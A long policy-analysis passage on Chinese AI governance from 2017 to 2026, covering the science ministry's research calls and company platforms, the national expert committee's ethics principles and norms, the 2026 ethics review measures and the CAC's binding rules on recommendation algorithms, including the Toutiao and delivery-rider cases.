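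Each year the Ministry of Science and Technology published a list of tasks and invited teams to compete for them. Its *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南* (2020) offered 560 million yuan for 22 tasks. Its *2021年度项目申报指南* (2021) offered 534 million for 21, and its *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022) offered 472 million for 16. The three calls offered about 1.6 billion yuan in total, roughly one per cent of the 150 billion yuan target set for the core industry by 2020.

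Many teams also had to find money elsewhere. In 2020, applied projects needed at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan from the state, and chip projects needed at least one. In 2021 the ministry asked for four yuan for every state yuan on two farming projects, including a system for diagnosing disease in pigs and poultry. Projects in basic theory, where companies had less reason to invest, needed no matching funds.

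The ministry sometimes set very exact requirements for the teams it funded. For one chip task in 2021, it specified the power consumption, the speed at several levels of numerical precision and the software frameworks the chip had to support. If two strong proposals took clearly different technical routes, it could fund both for a first stage and decide afterwards how to continue.

### Company platforms and pilot zones

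The "open innovation platforms" cost the ministry much less. A leading company would build software, datasets and tools for one branch of AI and open them to smaller firms. In November 2017 the ministry assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. SenseTime was given responsibility for computer vision in 2018. Ten more platforms followed in August 2019, including basic software for Huawei, financial services for Ping An and video perception for Hikvision, according to International Business Daily's *Leading the Transition of New and Old Driving Forces*.

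The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019) set out how the scheme worked. A company applied on its own recommendation or that of its provincial science department. Experts chosen by the ministry examined the application, and the ministry made the final selection. The company then supplied most of the money and sent in a report every year. The ministry could close a platform if its operator could no longer do the work or if the platform had "a negative effect on society", which the ministry did not define. It also told operators to follow the expert committee's governance principles, which otherwise carried no penalties.

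In return, companies got official backing and access to public institutions. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) links Alibaba to city infrastructure, Tencent to medical data, iFlytek to the courts and SenseTime to surveillance systems. Such access could be worth more than a grant, since a company can't easily buy hospital records or a city's traffic data. The platform operators also gained influence over technical standards, because smaller firms had to build on their tools.

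At least four of the eight companies that the United States sanctioned over Xinjiang in October 2019 had one of these platforms: Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. The ministry gave these companies national status, though it did not create their police business.

The pilot zones applied a similar method to cities. By the end of October 2019 the ministry had backed zones in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei, and it planned to add some counties. In a speech reported in Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), Li Meng said the zones were meant to demonstrate technology, try out policies and run social experiments. Local governments carried out the work, while the ministry chose the places and, if a trial went well, recommended the method to others.

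### From the plan to a hospital in Shenzhen

Medical imaging shows how far the ministry's influence reached. In the plan, the State Council called for AI that could read medical images, classify diseased tissue and support consultations between specialists. Four months later, the science ministry named Tencent to build the imaging platform. Tencent's system, Miying, soon became part of a partnership with a Shenzhen hospital centre that offered local people remote screening for diabetic eye damage.

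The ministry then paid for research on harder versions of the problem. In 2020 it asked for software that would combine several kinds of scan to help doctors treat tumours. The winning team had to test it in at least five top-grade hospitals, with at least 3,000 cases of each disease, and doctors had to accept more than 90 per cent of its suggestions. In 2021 the ministry asked for a system that could debate difficult cases with doctors. In a blind test, teams of doctors and software had to score higher on average than teams of doctors alone.

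The ministry could hold the research teams to these conditions because it paid them. Under the 2019 rules, it could ask Tencent for reports or take away the company's platform, but it could not make Tencent spend more. The ministry could match a company with a goal, but whether patients used the result depended on health officials, who regulated AI in diagnosis, and on finding a willing hospital for each project.

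### Stability, public safety and public services

The plan's strongest statement on social control comes near the beginning, in a paragraph on what AI could do for society. The paragraph opens with China's ageing population and environmental problems and mentions education, medicine, pensions and the courts. It then says that AI can give early warning of major developments in infrastructure and "social security operations", meaning the safe running of society rather than pensions. It adds that AI can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and will play "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability".

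The claim about group psychology goes beyond catching criminals to what people think before they act, which Xu argues is the hardest thing for dictatorships to learn. The drafters don't call AI irreplaceable for anything else, including medicine and economic growth. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, points out in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that the leadership put better public services and the control of unrest in the same paragraph. That pairing fits the official idea of social governance.

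The next paragraph lists social stability among the things AI might disturb, along with jobs, privacy and the law. The phrase does not appear again in the translation.

The practical instructions to the police are short and come under public safety, the third of four headings in the task on an intelligent society. The State Council wanted video analysis, biometric identification, "intelligent security and police products", and monitoring platforms for community management, criminal investigation and counter-terrorism. The rest of the paragraph is about food safety and natural disasters. A separate heading, social governance, covers government offices, courts, cities, transport and the environment, but not the police.

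Public services come first in that task and get more space. For education, the drafters wanted AI teaching assistants and lessons suited to each student. For health, they listed surgical robots, diagnosis, drug development and epidemic monitoring, with a separate entry for elder care. Elsewhere in the plan, they asked for programming lessons in schools and retraining for workers who might lose their jobs.

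Law and ethics come first among the plan's supporting measures. The State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, protection of privacy and an ethical code for people who design AI products. It also wanted "open and transparent" supervision and tougher action against the abuse of personal data. These demands appear in a passage about discipline in the AI industry. The paragraph on police technology sets no limits on its use and does not mention privacy.

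The amount of space the plan gives a topic is only a rough guide to its priority. Creemers and colleagues warn that the drafters included some phrases to placate rival agencies, because a State Council plan needs broad agreement. A sentence on stability could therefore be there to satisfy the security ministries. Two public statements make that less likely. At the July briefing, Li Meng cited public safety as an example of AI's benefits, explaining that officials had used cameras to review incidents afterwards and that smart systems could now warn them beforehand. In September 2017 Meng Jianzhu, then in charge of law enforcement in the Politburo, called for AI to improve prediction and warning in "social stability management", according to New America.

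The ministry's research calls suggest the opposite. In 2020, one of the 22 tasks dealt directly with social risk. It was to build a system that could gather information from 100,000 public sources in more than 20 languages and use at least 100 algorithms to detect risks and support decisions. Three tasks that year were on medicine and two on education. In 2021 the ministry gave "social governance" its own heading, but the three tasks under it were contact tracing, epidemic early warning and the delivery of emergency supplies. By 2022 the list included a study of how to legislate for trustworthy AI.

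No task in the 2020 and 2021 calls was specifically for the police, but software that reconstructs whom a person met during an epidemic could also help officers trace a protester's contacts. The police did not need the ministry's grants because they bought AI through their own contracts. The research calls are good evidence that the science ministry did not spend most of its AI money on social control, but weak evidence of the party-state's overall priorities. Although stability was an aim of the plan, most of the text and most of the ministry's tasks had other purposes.

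### Military-civilian integration

Military-civilian integration, also translated as military-civil fusion, is a national policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the armed forces and the civilian economy. It is one of the plan's six tasks, though its section is only one paragraph long. The State Council wanted AI to support military command, the simulation of operations and defence equipment. It asked for regular contact between universities, companies and the defence industry, and encouraged civilian researchers to take part in major defence projects. It also wanted defence technology to be put to civilian use.

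At the press briefing, Li Meng described this task more broadly as strengthening AI's support for national security. The PLA had three seats in the Promotion Office. Its members on the Strategic Advisory Committee included Lü Yueguang, a specialist in military-civilian integration, and Liu Zhong of the National University of Defense Technology. The committee also included Wu Manqing, an expert in defence electronics.

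It is harder to find out what the armed forces received. The 2020 research call included a task on swarms of at least 100 unmanned vehicles that could keep working under heavy interference. The ministry listed only civilian uses, such as disaster relief and deliveries, but a swarm that can withstand jamming would also interest an army. The call does not show whether the army ever used the results. Elsa Kania, who analysed the plan with Creemers and others, expected the PLA to try to use civilian advances but thought that transferring them between civilian and military use would not always be straightforward.

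Creemers thought foreign observers paid too much attention to the plan's military aims, which he saw as one goal among several, alongside dealing with rising health care costs and crowded city transport. The plan's section on the military is short, but almost any advance in computer vision or robotics could have a military use, so the armed forces stood to gain more than the section's length suggests.

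### How much the centre commanded

One view of the plan is that Beijing set a goal and the country carried it out, and officials did behave as if they had received an order. The planning commission, the industry ministry and the education ministry all produced AI policies within nine months, and many provinces and cities did the same. An official who ignored a document approved by the Politburo Standing Committee would have taken a serious risk.

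New America's two analysts, however, argue that the government was "riding a wave" of private development. The first four platforms covered work that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek were already doing, and the analysts suspected that officials wanted to take credit for it. DigiChina's 2019 study concludes that the platforms would probably have appeared without central planning, as similar ones did in other countries. Even at the plan's launch meeting, the science minister, Wan Gang, stressed the main role of enterprises, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*.

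Endorsement still changed what companies could do. Tencent might have built its imaging software anyway, but a national title made it easier to approach public hospitals. The title also gave officials a reason to favour one company in each field, and gave that company a reason to stay close to official priorities. Steering companies through rewards works best when the companies and the government already want roughly the same thing.

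Central direction mattered more where the market had left gaps. The plan acknowledged that China lacked original theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and the ministry put much of its research money into such areas. The sums were small, however, and the industry's growth can't show whether they made a difference, because nobody knows how large the industry would have become by 2025 without the plan. The plan called for research on natural language but did not mention large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

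Cities and development zones often went further than the central government had asked. Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, aimed for an AI industry of more than 500 billion yuan within about three years, according to China Daily's *Zhongguancun determined to develop AI industry* (2017). The national target for the core industry in 2020 was 150 billion yuan. The district was probably using a wider definition, but it was also competing for companies and attention. One development zone in Wuhan set up a 200-million-yuan annual fund for AI talent and innovation, more than a third of what the science ministry's main AI project offered nationwide in 2020.

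By 2018 Tan was warning the legislators that some local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into AI with unrealistic plans and might scatter just as quickly. The science ministry had helped to start the rush, but it did not control the local budgets that paid for it.

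## The national AI governance expert committee, from its 2019 principles to ethics review

The State Council set 2020 as the date for China's first ethical norms on AI. The science ministry gave the drafting to the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, a small advisory body it had created in early 2019. The committee published eight principles in June 2019 and a longer set of ethical norms in September 2021. The ministry also pressed for ethics reviews of new technology. That effort led to detailed rules for AI projects in April 2026, although by then the industry ministry was in charge.

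### Seven members and no power to make rules

The science ministry's Plan Promotion Office set up the committee, according to the official notice that accompanied the principles. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates this to February 2019, while DigiChina dates it to March, citing the committee's chair, Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. Xue said the committee's task was to research policy recommendations on AI governance and find areas for international cooperation.

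DigiChina listed seven members in June 2019. Besides Xue, four worked at universities or state research institutes: Li Renhan at Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun at Peking University, Gao Qiqi at East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng Yi at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two were Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial-recognition company Megvii. None came from the police, the courts, the CAC or a consumer group. The committee asked for suggestions online, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting.

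The committee can't issue departmental rules. In the 2021 norms, it gave itself the job of interpreting the text and guiding its implementation, but it could not inspect companies, order changes or impose fines. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out that the norms specify no enforcement method or punishments. The OECD lists them as non-binding.

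Seven people with other jobs wrote the 2019 principles as an advisory text. English-language accounts have made the committee sound grander than that. Liu's report called it "the AI branch of the Chinese government", and MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a detailed study of Chinese AI ethics, attributes the principles to the science ministry.

### The member from Megvii

Megvii sold facial recognition to the police, and the United States sanctioned it over Xinjiang four months after the principles were published. MERICS cites Megvii's and JD.com's seats as evidence that companies directly helped form policy recommendations. Yin's appointment also shows that the science ministry was willing to let a company that sold to the police help write about privacy.

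It doesn't show that Megvii shaped the result. Yin was one of seven members, and no known record of the drafting links him to a particular passage. The committee could also have avoided the subject of the police without a surveillance company's influence, since its members were advisers to a science ministry and had no authority over police forces. The 2017 plan had set no limits on police AI either.

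Megvii published AI principles and created an ethics committee to oversee them, which few Chinese companies had done. The company said the committee could investigate internally, hear from whistleblowers and make recommendations to the board. But one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined, and MERICS could not establish whether the committee had changed anything.

### The eight principles of 2019

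| Principle | What the committee asked for |
|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | AI that serves human well-being and fits human values; no misuse |
| Fairness and justice | Equal opportunity; less bias in data, algorithms and products |
| Inclusivity and sharing | Green development, help for disadvantaged groups, no data or platform monopolies |
| Respect for privacy | Rights to know and to choose; limits on handling personal data; a way to withdraw permission |
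| Safety and controllability | Systems that people can explain, audit and trace, and that withstand interference |
| Shared responsibility | Clear duties for developers, users and others; warnings about risks |
| Open collaboration | Work across disciplines and borders towards international rules |
| Agile governance | Early action on new risks; research into the dangers of more advanced AI |

MERICS found that some of the main points closely resemble EU guidelines. "Harmony" is the most distinctively Chinese item. MERICS suggests that the committee's phrase "human-machine harmony" may have been meant to prepare society for more monitoring by AI. A simpler explanation is that Zeng, one of the seven members, had led work on a separate set of "harmonious AI" principles that drew on Chinese philosophy.

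On privacy, the committee asked for boundaries at every stage, from collecting personal information to using it. It opposed theft, leaks and "other illegal collection or use", in DigiChina's translation, but did not object to collection that the law allows. A shop that secretly films its customers might break the law, while a police force that films the street outside might not.

The English versions use stronger language on human rights than the Chinese original. DigiChina's version and one posted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences both say "respecting human rights". The Chinese text uses *renlei quanyi*, roughly "the rights and interests of humankind", instead of *renquan*, the usual term for human rights, which the committee did use in its 2021 norms. MERICS warns readers not to take the English phrase as support for liberal democratic values, and the Chinese wording is another reason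 for caution.

The same sentence makes "societal security" a condition of AI development. MERICS understands the Chinese term, *shehui anquan*, as maintaining stability by putting collective well-being, as the Party defines it, before individual freedom. The committee did not say whether security or rights should take priority. A police chief could therefore cite the first half of the sentence to justify a camera network. A resident could object by citing the second half, but in practice the police chief would prevail because the committee gave the resident nowhere to complain.

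The principles do not mention the police or the phrase "social stability", which the State Council had used in the 2017 plan.

### The ethical norms of 2021

The committee released its second text at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. In an interview on Tsinghua University's website, Xue argued that small problems with a new technology could build up until all of society opposed it. He hoped the norms would give companies a clear standard and government departments a useful guide.

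The norms have 25 articles and are much more specific than the principles. Six basic requirements apply to everyone: human well-being, fairness, privacy, human control, accountability and "ethical literacy", meaning knowledge of AI ethics. Another 18 apply to particular activities. Developers should review their own work and refuse to join unethical research. Suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI, explain its limits and offer a simple way to switch it off. They should also plan for emergencies and for compensating people for losses. Users should report security flaws and gaps in the law.

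The committee went well beyond its earlier text in its provisions on human control. It wrote that people may refuse an AI service, and that they may leave an interaction with AI or stop a system at any time. It also wrote that humans always bear the final responsibility.

The first group of specific requirements in the committee's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is for people who manage AI, which the committee defined as planning, making rules and standards, allocating resources and supervising. Article 7 requires them to set clear limits on their power and to respect privacy, freedom and dignity, and it prohibits the improper use of power to infringe people's legal rights. The norms are therefore broader than AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, suggests by classifying them as mainly for the private sector.

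That is the closest the committee came to restraining the state, but it doesn't fit police surveillance well. The committee's definition of "use" includes buying and operating a system, so an officer who searches for a face in street video is a user, not someone planning or supervising AI. Users should avoid misuse, obey the law and respect other people's right not to use AI. The right to leave an interaction doesn't help a pedestrian who can't avoid the camera. Users also must not endanger national or public security, which the police would say they are protecting.

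The committee did not exempt the police, so the norms formally apply to them, but this makes little difference because there is no complaints procedure or penalty.

### Did companies change their behaviour?

A year after the principles came out, Xue judged them an initial success, according to Dou (2020), *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*. He said they had attracted wide attention and some international recognition, and that more AI companies had written internal policies based on them. But he also said companies should collect less user data and take better care of the data they already held.

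This is weak evidence of an effect, because Xue was assessing his own committee's work and Dou's report names no company that changed a product. Some companies had also acted earlier. Tencent issued fairly detailed AI principles in 2018, before the committee existed.

MERICS found a large gap between principles and practice. Most corporate codes lacked concrete measures, and few companies had created procedures to carry them out. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that sells to the government has another reason to hold back, because the government may want products that the company's code should rule out. MERICS acknowledges that other countries have the same gap but considers it wider in China, where the Party ranks political security above individual rights. It considers many Chinese scholars sincere in the ethics debate, and it thinks the leadership sees no contradiction between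 protecting consumers from companies and watching people it regards as a threat.

Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, compared the science ministry's approach with two others. The CAC wrote binding rules for online algorithms. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, tested AI products and certified "trustworthy" ones, beginning with facial recognition in November 2021. The science ministry's approach was the lightest because it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan thought this was out of step with the government's increasing intervention in technology companies.

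Sheehan did see one sign of influence. In September 2021 the CAC published a three-year road map for regulating algorithms, which mentioned ethics review committees inside companies. He thought the science ministry had probably asked for the committees to be included.

By 2026 Xue's position had moved closer to the critics'. In a speech translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he said he wanted fairness and transparency to become "measurable and enforceable technical requirements rather than slogans".

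### "Controllable" and "agile"

The committee's vocabulary has lasted better than its authority, though not all of it was original. The State Council had already called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in 2017. The committee repeated the idea in 2019, and its 2021 norms made it somewhat more specific by adding the rights to refuse and to stop a system. Like those norms, the 2026 ethics measures pair "controllable" with "trustworthy". They also direct reviewers to check that users can intervene in a system's basic operation.

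"Agile governance" means dealing with problems as they appear and adjusting the rules as the technology changes, without waiting for one comprehensive law. It was the last of the eight principles and the first of the 2021 requirements for managers. In his 2026 speech, Xue listed it among the approaches that other countries are exploring.

China's regulators have worked in roughly this way. An account published by Tsinghua University calls this "learning by doing" and describes a sequence of principles first, then basic laws, then rules for particular technologies. But the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before the committee wrote anything. Regulators also had their own reasons to proceed piece by piece, and nobody has shown that they got the method from the committee.

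In the best-known claim of lasting influence, Sheehan writes that principles from the science ministry's expert committees have continued to influence the language of documents such as the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 statement of what it wants from international AI rules. He claims an influence only on language, and he does not say which phrases the initiative took from the principles. Shared wording is limited evidence, since "controllable" was already State Council language and much of the rest was common internationally.

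### How ethics review became compulsory

The science ministry also published draft guidelines in July 2021 asking universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal committees on the ethics of their research. In March 2022 the country's highest Party and state bodies, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, issued a version of the draft as joint opinions. The opinions singled out AI, the life sciences and medicine as areas of particular concern. Sheehan lists them among China's main AI governance documents.

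Trial measures on ethics review followed in 2023, covering science and technology in general. They required organisations to review their own projects and outside experts to check the riskiest ones. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial translation of the latest rules, calls this arrangement the core of the system. The 2023 high-risk list already included some kinds of AI, such as systems able to sway public opinion.

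The industry ministry published draft measures specifically for AI in August 2025 and issued the final trial measures with nine other agencies on 3 April 2026. The science ministry, reorganised in 2023, still coordinates supervision of research ethics across all fields and helps write the high-risk list. The industry ministry leads on AI and is mainly responsible for interpreting the measures.

The expert committee has no role in these reviews. In the translation, "the Committee" means the ethics committee inside each company, university or hospital. The legal basis in Article 1 includes the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures but not the expert committee's principles or norms.

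### The steps of a review

The 2026 measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

1. The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee. If the company has none, or its committee can't handle the case, the application goes to an outside "service centre". The application describes the algorithm, the data, the funding and the intended users. It also assesses the risks and explains what the company would do in an emergency.
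2. The committee chooses a procedure. An ordinary review needs at least five members, with different kinds of expertise. Two members can handle a project that is no riskier than everyday life. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish within 72 hours.
3. Within 30 days the committee approves the project, asks for changes or refuses. The project leader has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes back to the same committee.
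4. If the project is on the high-risk list, experts re-examine the first decision within another 30 days. Provincial authorities organise this for most companies, and ministries do it for large central state enterprises and central institutions. The company's committee then makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion.
5. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year as a rule, or every six months if they are high-risk. It can suspend or end a project when the risks change.

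Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Five of these six match basic requirements in the expert committee's 2021 norms, which list ethical literacy instead of transparency. This overlap is the clearest trace of the committee's work in any later rule, although most international lists of AI principles contain the same items. The separate privacy test was added after the 2025 draft, which is translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026).

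The committees' independence is the weak point, because a company must provide its committee with staff, offices and money while also ensuring that it can work independently. Outside experts provide a real check, but only for projects on the high-risk list. The measures create no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific research, so the punishment for skipping a review depends on those laws.

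The police are again largely outside the system. A company that develops face-matching software for them would need a review if the work posed one of the listed risks. On an ordinary reading, a police force that only uses the finished software would not need one, because it is not doing research or development. CSET's list of the eleven bodies that wrote the 2025 draft does not include the police ministry.

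It is too early to say how strict the reviews are. In August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice minister of industry, said that several cities were being organised to carry them out, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*. The report gives no figures for projects approved or refused.

### Why the ability to mobilise people counts as a high risk

The high-risk list has three entries. Two concern ordinary safety: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, and highly autonomous decision-making where someone could get hurt. The other covers models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, "social mobilization" and "social consciousness".

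The ministries did not explain this entry, but its wording resembles the test for the CAC's algorithm registry. A news algorithm can determine whether a million people see the same complaint, and a messaging service can help them arrange to meet. Both matter to officials responsible for social stability, even if every message is true. Political control explains the entry better than the concern, shared by governments elsewhere, that such systems can spread false rumours or manipulate their users. The ministries chose the ability to mobilise people as the test and did not require deception or harm.

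CSET goes further in its introduction to the draft, describing the reviews as a way to confirm that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The draft's articles on scope and review criteria mention public order but not the Party, and most of what reviewers must check has no obvious political content. CSET's description fits the public-opinion entry much better than it fits, for example, a review of surgical software.

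The six review criteria don't cover how to judge political content, even for systems on this list. Article 26 suggests that the internet regulator, the CAC, will make that judgment. Expert re-examination may be unnecessary if a system already needs registration, filing or approval under the rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and if those procedures cover ethics. The news algorithm in the example is such a system. Geopolitechs describes expert review as mandatory for AI that affects public opinion, but under this exception the CAC's procedures could take its place. The industry ministry and its partners marked these systems as high-risk and left room for the CAC to keep control of them.

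### The committee since 2021

The 2021 norms are the expert committee's last known publication. No later meeting, recommendation or decision is publicly known. The committee promised to revise the norms as AI developed, but no revised version has appeared, even though ChatGPT came out 14 months after the norms and greatly changed the field.

SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a conference profile, still lists Zeng as a member of the committee, and Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) gives Xue the title of director. These titles suggest that nobody has formally dissolved the committee, but they don't show that it still meets. When the Party newspaper People's Daily interviewed Xue about AI governance in July 2026, the introduction in Pekingnology (2026) gave his university posts but did not mention the committee. The committee may advise the ministry in private. Its members also have other ways to be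 heard. Zeng has served on United Nations expert groups, and Xue took part in a discussion of AI risks on Capitol Hill in May 2026.

More recent news about a Chinese "AI committee" may well refer to a different body.

- The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission deals with ethics in all the sciences, including medicine and genetics. The 2023 reform plan placed it under the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission as an expert body.
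- The industry ministry's AI Standardization Technical Committee dates from December 2024. It drafts industry standards on subjects such as model testing, datasets and risk management. Its 41 members include managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024).
- The World Internet Conference's Specialized Committee on AI promotes international exchange and has more than 170 members, as China Daily (2024) reported when it first met that November. They include foreigners such as the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, according to the South China Morning Post. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, chairs it, and it held another full meeting in November 2025.

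## How content control produced the first binding algorithm rules, 2017 to 2022

While the expert committee was writing principles without penalties, the CAC was preparing binding rules. It started with the software that chooses what people see on their phones, rather than with robots or surveillance cameras. Many of the cameras served the police, and the CAC's main job since its founding in 2014 had been to control online content. News feeds threatened the Party's power, held since 1949, to decide which stories the public noticed.

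### Toutiao and the missing editor

China's rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of a dispute over a news app, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024). The app, Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), gives each user a personal stream of stories. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched it in 2012, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China.

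In 2016 Xi Jinping demanded that official media serve the Party. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao only matched people with what interested them, did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. On 23 December the Party newspaper People's Daily replied, without naming Toutiao, that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

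In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. The first article blamed them for spreading vulgar content, and the second for trapping readers in an "information cocoon". The third accused Toutiao of copyright abuses and called on the government to improve its regulations.

The CAC's Beijing branch then summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017. Two days later the app replaced its default feed of social news with a "New Era" channel, named after one of Xi's slogans. In April 2018 regulators made app stores stop offering Toutiao for up to three weeks and permanently closed ByteDance's joke app, Neihan Duanzi. Sheehan attributes the Toutiao suspension to the CAC, but TechNode (2018) reported that the broadcasting regulator had ordered it. Both agencies had summoned the company that month, so the CAC was not yet the only regulator in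 the field.

Zhang apologised publicly and promised to expand the company's censorship staff to 10,000, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). He wrote that technology "must be led by the socialist core value system" (translated by the China Media Project). He also promised more content from "authoritative media", meaning media the Party controls.

Some of the complaints were about real harm. In 2016 a student died after bogus medical treatment that he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu, and in March 2018 state television accused Toutiao of running dubious medical advertisements. An employee of another app told Sheehan that his team put more sexual content into people's feeds whenever user numbers fell. Zhang also had a commercial reason to avoid serious news. Meng and Dai reported in *China’s king of titillating content Jinri Toutiao issues apology* that he told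 investors viewership dropped steeply in tests when the app offered international affairs or science.

Even so, Sheehan considers the Party's loss of control over the news the main reason for the later rules, and the company's concessions support his view. A "New Era" channel and more stories from Party media restore official stories to the top of the feed but do nothing about false medical claims or stolen articles. When a newspaper or website gave prominence to an unwelcome story, officials could find the person who had chosen it. Toutiao left that choice to software, which showed different people different news, so the Party could no longer count on everyone seeing the same account of an event.

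### From punishment to regulation

The CAC first sought technical help, asking an industry alliance in early 2019 to form a committee on AI and online content, led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank. The committee studied recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and software for detecting banned material. It drafted a pledge for companies to sign, and by 2020 its technical requirements had become the basis for a certificate for news recommendation systems.

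In December 2019 the CAC issued broad rules that divided online content into positive, negative and illegal material. Platforms had to use their algorithms to promote the first, resist the second and block the third. They also had to respect users' choices, but the CAC did not explain how.

After the Central Committee's 2020 programme on the rule of law, the CAC began work on separate rules for recommendation algorithms. Its officials knew a lot about controlling content but less about AI, so they relied on outside experts. The agency may consult more than a hundred experts for a single regulation and ask some of them to draft passages. It published a draft in August 2021 and issued the final version with three other agencies on 31 December. The rules, which do not use the term "artificial intelligence", took effect on 1 March 2022.

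### What the recommendation rules require

The rules apply to five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter search results or schedule work. The table follows the final text in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

| Group | Main duties of companies | Fine in the rules themselves |
|---|---|---|
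| Content | Spread "positive energy"; show approved material on front pages and trending lists; detect banned material | Only for some duties, such as keeping a database to detect banned material |
| User rights | Let people switch off recommendations and delete personal tags; explain decisions that seriously affect them; handle complaints | Yes, but not for the special protections for children and the elderly |
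| Business practices | No unfair competition or unreasonable price differences; protect the pay and rest of workers whom algorithms schedule | No |

The content duties respond to the complaint that algorithmic feeds had no editor. Under Article 11, companies must set up ways for staff to intervene manually, and must show material that fits "mainstream value orientations" where users are most likely to look. Article 14 forbids companies to control trending lists in order to influence public opinion or avoid supervision. The CAC did not object to manipulating what people see for approved purposes, so a platform can comply with the rules while moving an official story up a trending list, but may break them by hiding a scandal to please an advertiser.

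The agency also barred platforms from recording an illegal or "harmful" topic as one of a user's interests and then recommending more of it. Platforms that carry news need a permit and may use only state-approved sources.

The rules give rights to all users, whatever they read. Companies must tell people when they use an algorithm and publish its basic principles. People can turn off personalised recommendations or delete individual tags, such as one that marks them as interested in baby products. Companies may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending.

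Two of the protections became weaker during drafting. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) would have let users demand an explanation and a remedy if they believed an algorithm had seriously affected them. The final version keeps the explanation but replaces the remedy with liability "according to the law". The CAC also dropped a ban on discriminatory or biased user tags.

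Other agencies had more influence on the business rules. The ban on using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour appeared only in the final version, after the market regulator became a co-signatory, and Sheehan thinks that agency probably asked for it. The draft already included the rule on prices, which prohibits a shopping app, for example, from charging a regular customer more because her purchase history suggests that she will pay it.

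Fines under the rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, up from 5,000 to 30,000 in the draft. Even the maximum is very little for a company like ByteDance, although officials can also order a service to stop posting new information. Where the rules set no fine, officials must look for a penalty in other laws and regulations. These limits matter less for content control, because regulators had already removed Toutiao from app stores without these rules, but no regulator had a comparable record of acting for delivery workers.

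### The delivery riders

By 2020 about six million people delivered restaurant meals in China, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98 per cent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set time limits and determined pay. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu, which belongs to a state-owned publisher, published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", a six-month investigation that the collective Chuang (2020) translated.

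A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders risked bad reviews, lower pay and dismissal if they were late, and many sped, ran red lights or rode against the traffic. One in Shanghai estimated he would complete only half as many orders if he obeyed the traffic laws. Sun Ping, a researcher who had studied riders since 2017, called this behaviour an "inverse algorithm" and considered the shrinking time limits the most important cause of the rise in accidents. In the first half of 2017, Shanghai police recorded a death or injury among delivery riders about every two days.

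The article received more than three million views through its original link on the social network Weibo alone. Ele.me responded by letting customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of flexibility and promised more time in bad weather. Critics said Ele.me had passed the responsibility to its customers.

In July 2021 the State Council told platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, then told food delivery companies to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm" when setting time limits. In August the CAC included a clause on scheduling in its draft rules. The final clause, Article 20, also referred specifically to pay and rest.

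The link between the article and the clause is unusually well documented for Chinese policy. Advisers who had worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted the clause. He adds that the CAC is especially sensitive to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion.

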